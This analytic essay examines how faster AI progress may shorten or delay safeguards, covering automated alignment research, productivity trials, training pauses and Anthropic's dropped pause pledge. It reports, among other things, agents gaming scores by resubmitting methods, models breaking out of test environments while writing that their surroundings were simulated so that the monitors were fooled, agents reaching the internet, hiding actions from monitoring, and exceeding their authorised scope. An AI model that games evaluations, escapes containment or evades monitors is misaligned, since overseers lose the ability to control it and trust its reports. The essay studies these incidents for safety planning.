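The formula for lead time assumes that the two dates are independent, so that news of an early capability would not change the estimate of how long the safeguard will take. This is doubtful, because the pace of AI progress may affect both dates. Better AI models bring the dangerous capability closer, but they may also help engineers finish the safeguard. A developer needs less lead time than the formula gives if early capabilities usually come with early safeguards, and more if fast progress delays safeguards.

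### What a correlation does to the lead time

The correlation *ρ* (rho) measures how closely the logarithms of the arrival time *C* and the overrun ratio *R* move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If *ρ* is positive, capabilities that arrive sooner than forecast tend to come with smaller overruns, and if it is negative, with larger ones.

When two quantities move together, the difference between them varies less. The combined uncertainty about the dates, which was √(*s*² + *r*²) in the independent case, becomes

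√(*s*² + *r*² − 2*ρsr*).

In the earlier example, the forecast arrival was 24 months away, the typical project took 1.25 times as long as planned, and *s* and *r* were both 0.4. The square root is then about 0.57 if *ρ* is 0, and exactly 0.4 if *ρ* is 0.5. For a 90% chance of being ready when *ρ* is 0.5, a planner divides 24 months by 1.25 × e^(1.28 × 0.4), about 2.09, and gets 11.5 months.

| *ρ* | Longest plan for a 90% chance | Lead time for a 12-month plan | Chance that a 12-month plan is ready in 24 months |
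|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 months | 25 months | 88% |
| 0 | 9.3 months | 31 months | 80% |
| −0.5 | 7.9 months | 36 months | 75% |

A wrong guess about *ρ* can lead the planner to overestimate her chance of being ready. If she accepts an 11.5-month project because she assumes *ρ* is 0.5, and the true value is −0.5, her chance is 77% instead of 90%.

A positive correlation helps only a project that would typically finish before the capability arrives. In this example, a 24-month plan typically finishes in month 30, six months too late. It succeeds only if the work goes unusually well or the capability arrives unusually late. A positive correlation makes either less likely to help, because the two dates tend to be early or late together. The chance of success falls from 35% when *ρ* is 0 to 29% when it is 0.5.

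The correlation *ρ* also covers only surprises. If a team already expects help from AI tools, that help shortens its planned schedule but does not lower its overrun ratio. The correlation is positive only if unexpectedly fast AI progress shortens the work by more than the team allowed for.

### AI agents that do safety research

Alignment research is work on making AI models behave as intended. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models could speed up this research as much as they speed up the building of their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who worked on the project, wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress in alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers". If so, AI agents that can do some of the research should bring the finishing date forward.

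In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the most detailed test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from a separate program, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

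For each fault, Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five public benchmarks (standard tests). They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

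The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea for every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result partly reflects luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%, but the human figure is for the average idea. Against the best human idea, Anthropic puts the agents'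 advantage at 20%.

A second experiment is closer to the problem a developer faces, because a developer has only its current models to help prepare the next one. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these percentages, so the 65% may overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive long further training on other tasks.

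These experiments are good evidence that AI can shorten the search for a fix when a trustworthy score already exists. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, which took days instead of weeks or months, also supports this. But somebody has to build the score first, and some faults are too new or too rare to have one. Chen and colleagues add that harder faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. That would weaken the correlation when developers need it most.

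Automated work also needs checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Convincing work that contains an unnoticed mistake is a harder problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so both people and agents may miss the same systematic errors. A team would then record an early finishing date for a safeguard that does not work.

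### How much faster do AI tools make people?

Most safeguard work still involves people using AI tools, and people have misjudged the effect of these tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

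The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer than they would have without AI. Suppose a team makes the same mistake about a job that it knows would take 100 hours without AI. It will plan for 76 hours and take 119, an overrun ratio of about 1.6. This sort of error increases the typical overrun, *m*, but it changes *ρ* only if teams misjudge their tools more, or less, when AI progress is unexpectedly fast.

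The tools in that trial are now several generations old. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no change. METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed the largest savings, and METR thinks programmers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier.

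People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that they use AI for extra tasks that are now easy but don't matter much, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a researcher's data. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know the first trial best, gave the lowest estimates. In two extreme cases where METR could inspect the public results, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain.

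AI tools probably save programmers time now, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The saving on a whole safeguard is even less certain, because the tasks in the first trial took two hours on average and neither trial was about safety work.

### How fast progress can delay a safeguard

A safeguard for a stronger model may have to withstand more. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it concluded in early April that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". Its newest model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were running more autonomous agents than its monitoring could handle. A security team that had planned its work a year earlier would have had to add to the plan.

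Stronger models can also defeat a safeguard that worked on weaker ones. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems because a test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught the three main incidents. They would have missed the most serious one, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

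However, newer models aren't always harder to protect against. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even so, Anthropic says monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

Quick development can also create more checking than people can do. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and some of these tasks accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026 the company was making tasks faster than it could vet them, because a person had to judge each one that automated checks flagged. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

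#### Where the staff come from

Urgent problems pull people away from planned work, which can help or harm a safeguard. In the April security effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The effort began before the company discovered the break-ins, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

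Most of these people came from outside safety work, so the move probably sped up the security improvements and may have slowed the next model. Both effects make a safeguard more likely to be ready in time. If the company moves staff whenever progress is unexpectedly fast, they are also evidence that the two dates are positively correlated. But Anthropic put the security work ahead of other work, including research where necessary, and a less urgent safeguard can lose its staff this way, as the extreme-security prototype did in May.

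The evidence from the pauses after the break-ins is also mixed. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, while it improved the test environments. Any safeguard that needed those tests had to wait. Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks over the same period, which may have delayed new capabilities too. If an incident delays both dates by a month, the gap between them stays the same.

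#### Tests that end too late

Wet-lab studies, in which people do real laboratory work, are the clearest case of safety work that cannot keep up with new models. Anthropic supported a large one because its models had passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons risk. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

Suppose a trial takes nine months. If a new model comes out every six months, one newer model will exist when the trial ends. If models come out every three months, there will be three, and the trial will still take nine months because the participants don't work any faster. When a safeguard needs evidence about the current model before it can count as finished, faster progress delays it. Quick tests don't solve this, because they stop being informative too soon. Stanford's institute for AI reports that models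 now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years (Stanford HAI, 2026).

A slow trial does not have to delay a safeguard if the developer turns the safeguard on before the evidence is complete, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

### Which parts of the work can AI shorten?

The evidence points in both directions mainly because a safeguard consists of different kinds of work:

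| Work | What limits its speed | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing classifiers and monitoring software | engineers' time, then human review | shorter, until review becomes the limit |
| Searching for attacks | number of attempts | much shorter, though attackers get better tools too |
| Human trials | participants and laboratory work | little change |
| Building secure data centres | crews, materials and permits | little change |
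| Buying specialised equipment | suppliers' capacity | little change |
| Outside certification | regulators' staff and procedures | little change unless regulators use AI too |

The last three rows are guesses based on what usually limits such work, not measurements of AI's effect on it.

Even a very large saving on one part has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast, and the parts follow one another, the project takes

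1 − *a* + *a* / *k*

of its original time. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into an example of it, because human review became the constraint once AI was writing most of the code.

Suppose a 12-month safeguard requires six months of coding and attack search, followed by six months of procurement and certification. If unexpectedly good AI makes the first half three times as fast, the safeguard takes 8 months, and speeding up that half further can never bring the total below 6. If the same progress brings the dangerous capability forward from month 24 to month 12, the safeguard is ready 4 months before the capability instead of 12. Without the help from AI, the developer would have had no time to spare, so the help is valuable, but the developer still has much less time than it expected. If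 the stronger model also requires four more months of testing, the safeguard is ready only when the capability arrives.

The correlation therefore probably differs from one safeguard to another. It is most likely to be positive for a classifier that engineers can build and test entirely in software, close to zero for physical security, and negative for a safeguard that depends on long trials. Until there is better evidence, a planner could reasonably assume a correlation of zero, then check whether her plan still gives her an acceptable chance of having the safeguard ready in time if the correlation is −0.5. She should assume a positive correlation, and shorten her lead time accordingly, only if her own projects have finished faster as models improved.

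### What it would take to measure the correlation

Nobody seems to have measured *ρ*. To estimate it, a researcher would need four dates for each safeguard: the capability's forecast arrival and the safeguard's planned finish, both recorded when work began, and the actual dates of each. Anthropic's Roadmap comes close, because it sets target dates beside the early-2027 forecast for automated research. But that forecast is the earliest date the company found plausible, not a median, so researchers can't use it to measure how far ahead of the forecast the capability arrived.

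The number of capabilities limits estimates of *ρ* more than the number of safeguards does. Five safeguards against the same capability share one arrival date, so they provide much less information about *ρ* than five separate pairs would. With ten independent pairs and an estimated correlation of 0.5, the 95% range would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, so a planner couldn't tell whether to add time or remove it. With 30 pairs, the range would run from about 0.2 to 0.7, but it could take many years for 30 dangerous capabilities to arrive.

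Developers could get some evidence sooner by recording why each safeguard's finishing date moved. They would need to log the hours spent on each part of the work, the AI model the team used, any staff who joined or left, changes to the requirements, and tests repeated because a newer model had come out. A researcher could then see whether coding and searching for attacks take less time with each generation of models, and whether the time saved goes into extra testing.

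An experiment could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving teams similar safety tasks and randomly assigning each team an older or a newer model. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that spoiled METR's second trial. METR has suggested short, intensive experiments and fixed tasks to avoid the same problem. For a safeguard, the measured time should include independent testers' attempts to break the result.

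## What if the safeguards cannot be ready in time?

A developer may find that it needs more lead time than it has. In the earlier example, a 12-month safeguard needed about 31 months of lead time for a 90% chance of being ready, but it had only 24, which left an 80% chance. The developer can accept the risk of a late safeguard, get some protection working sooner, limit who uses the model, or delay the model.

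### Getting some protection working sooner

The simplest response is to start before anyone is sure that a model will cross the threshold, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. The drawback is that the work may turn out to be unnecessary or aimed at the wrong danger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, is still unsure whether the company's work on jailbreaks was worth all the effort. An early start also has to be planned in advance, so a team that discovers today that it should have started seven months ago needs another response.

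One is to split the safeguard into parts that each protect on their own. Suppose the team divides its 12-month plan into three equal parts and covers the most dangerous misuse first. Testing the first two parts separately adds a month to each, so the whole plan now takes 14 months. With the same forecast and the same typical overruns, the chances are:

| What the team has to finish | Planned time | Chance that it is ready |
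|---|---|---|
| The whole safeguard, built as one piece | 12 months | 80% |
| The first part | 5 months | 99% |
| The first two parts | 10 months | 88% |
| All three parts | 14 months | 71% |

The developer is now almost certain to have some protection, but less likely to have all of it. This is a good trade if the first part covers most of the danger, but not if attackers can go around that part. For example, securing half the servers that hold a model's weights achieves little, because a thief needs only one copy.

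Developers can also use a weaker measure until the full safeguard is ready. Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protection that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. That may be the best it can do for now, but it doesn't commit to reaching the higher level alone, so the weaker measure has no fixed end date. An interim measure can also fail before the permanent one is ready, as the FAA's emergency order to 737 MAX pilots did.

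Restricting access to a model reduces what its safeguards have to do. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 standard so that only models open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming. It required access controls and monitoring instead for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users. A developer can therefore release a model to a few vetted customers months before it could release it to everyone. The developer loses revenue in the meantime, and people with harmless uses have to wait. Restricted access also does little to prevent dangers inside the company, such as an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment.

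### Holding back a model

If none of this is enough, the developer can hold the model until the safeguard is ready. In the example, being willing to wait up to five months raises the chance of having the safeguard in time from 80% to about 90%. The developer would have to start work on the safeguard seven months earlier to get the same improvement. It would have to hold the model in only about one case in five, whereas it would have to start early every time.

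Somebody can steal the weights once training is finished, so delaying only the release does not give the security team more time. If the danger arises during training, the developer has to stop training.

OpenAI delayed training twice in 2026. In July, a swarm of its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

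In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on October 1.

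This is good evidence that a short pause can produce real repairs, but weaker evidence that the safeguards were finished, because OpenAI decided for itself when they were good enough. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may exist. On October 22, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

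OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The restart on October 1 covered training and internal use, so it remained unclear whether or when the public would get the model. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to Business Today.

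These training pauses lasted between 11 days and six weeks, which is long enough to repair a fault. A safeguard that was planned to take 12 months but takes 18 would need a much longer pause, and it is unclear whether a developer would accept one.

Holding back a model delays the need for a safeguard only for that model. Suppose a rival reaches the same capability two months later and releases its model without a safeguard. A five-month hold then delays the danger to the public by only two months. The hold still prevents harm from the developer's own model during all five months, but for the last three, customers can't choose the developer's safer product over the rival's.

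### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a pledge to pause if its safeguards were late. Under such a rule, an overrun delays the model instead of leaving it unprotected.

The pledge always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. GovAI notes that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. The company could then lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, though it said it would also press the US government to act.

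Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the removal to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet do so. Anthropic stated in November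 that it had met the threshold, so the first promise depends mainly on how close its competitors are.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which may be when safeguards are most likely to be late. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and Version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Both statements leave the decision to the company's judgment at the time.

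#### Protection against states

Karnofsky's case for the change rests largely on lead time. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection by then without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. GovAI reports that he also claims RAND Security Level 5, which is higher still, isn't currently possible.

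If the safety work were planned to take four years (an invented figure) and the capability were forecast to arrive in two, the readiness formula would give about a 5% chance of being ready in time, assuming the same typical overruns as before. Splitting the work or adding a few months would hardly help.

Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone would be a mistake, because some competitors were not far behind and would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous, so a pause might look like a false alarm. The pledge also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop.

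#### The case for keeping the pledge

Critics mainly object that Anthropic removed the consequence of being late. GovAI argues that the pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate protection, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A published report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Other critics expect Anthropic to invest less in precautions now that it doesn't have to pause when they aren't ready. Some relied on the pledge when deciding whether to support the company, and trust its new promises less.

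Karnofsky replied that the old policy worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal. Missing a public goal is still embarrassing and can affect performance reviews. He also thinks people work harder towards a target they believe they can reach. GovAI was less worried than other critics because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It preferred an open change to a pledge that the company would break or avoid by using the exception.

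The reply is convincing for protection against states, which may take years and might achieve little if a thief could steal a similar model from a competitor, but it is less convincing for a safeguard that is nearly finished. Anthropic could have kept a limited pledge, such as holding any model for up to three months while it completed the protections. This would have dealt with many ordinary overruns, with a known limit on the delay. It is not yet clear whether safeguards will now finish later, because the company has worked under public goals for less than a year.

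### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator could set one limit on delay for everyone and another on danger. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) when both limits can hold if the regulator must set them before it knows how productive safety research is. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

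Gan models the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The *hazard* is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.

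Without any safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario has a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in operation. The regulator's ceiling is 0.0492, so the lab has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs about 17.2 months.

At full speed, development takes 18 months, and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, which makes 30 months in total. The lab can therefore succeed only if the productivity of its safety research is at least

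17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

of the value that Gan fitted to his scenario. In the terms used for other projects, the safety research may take at most about 1.7 times as long as expected. Positive train control would just have met that limit, and the 737 MAX fix would have missed it by a wide margin.

The 0.57 figure is too generous because it assumes the lab spends everything on safety, in which case it never builds the final model. Gan tests a policy in which the lab spends a year only on safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. The lab's computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy stays within both limits if productivity is at least 0.69, which means the research can take about 1.4 times as long as expected. More than one in five of the international IT projects had larger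 overruns than that.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value over five years, because in the model the services become far more valuable later.

If the lab keeps its usual share of safety research during a pause and then continues as before, each month of pause helps less the later it comes. After month 15.9 of the 18, pausing increases the total risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge. But if stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge lost its value along the way, the best time to start a 12-month pause with extra safety research would be month 9.2.

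#### Where the numbers come from

Most of these figures are judgments or assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Development time at full speed | 18 months | judgment of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | judgment of the same group |
| Chance if outside assessors cap the risk | 40% | judgment of the same group |
| Acceptable delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | judgment of the same group |
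| Growth in computing power | doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | fitted to the judgments |
| Ceiling on the hazard | 0.0492 a month | Gan's choice, set to use up the year of delay |

The fitted productivity is the value at which a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan also assumes that the cap on risk can be treated as a pause of this kind. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces such a risk, so the fitted value is a guess, and "0.57 of the fitted value" depends on that guess.

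Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. He finds that a lower probability leaves his limits on productivity unchanged, but only because he lowers the regulator's ceiling by the same proportion. If the probability at full speed were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the lab would need about 6 months of safety research instead of 17, and the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.21. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the limits depend on one another than for setting them.

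#### A guarantee or a probability

Gan requires the limits to hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out, whereas the readiness formula requires only a chosen chance of success, such as 90%. Suppose a regulator thinks the productivity has a median of 1, relative to the fitted value, and a log spread of 0.5. It then has an 87% chance of exceeding 0.57 and a 77% chance of exceeding 0.69. A regulator who wanted a 75% chance of keeping both limits could therefore adopt Gan's policy, but no policy would give a 90% chance.

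A regulator who wants a guarantee doesn't need to choose a probability distribution for productivity, but must assume a minimum, which is hard to defend for research that may fail completely. If productivity could be close to zero, no policy can guarantee both limits. The regulator can still use a probability target in that case, but it can hide how bad the failures would be. When a catastrophe would be irreversible, there is good reason to consider the worst plausible productivity as well as the chance of success.

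If the regulator can rule out only values below 0.4, it cannot keep both limits. It would have to raise the allowed delay from 12 months to at least 25, or raise the ceiling to at least 0.17 a month, more than three times as high. Gan leaves the rival out of the model and assumes that the lab obeys the rule, so the model cannot show whether 25 months of delay would be safer than the higher ceiling.
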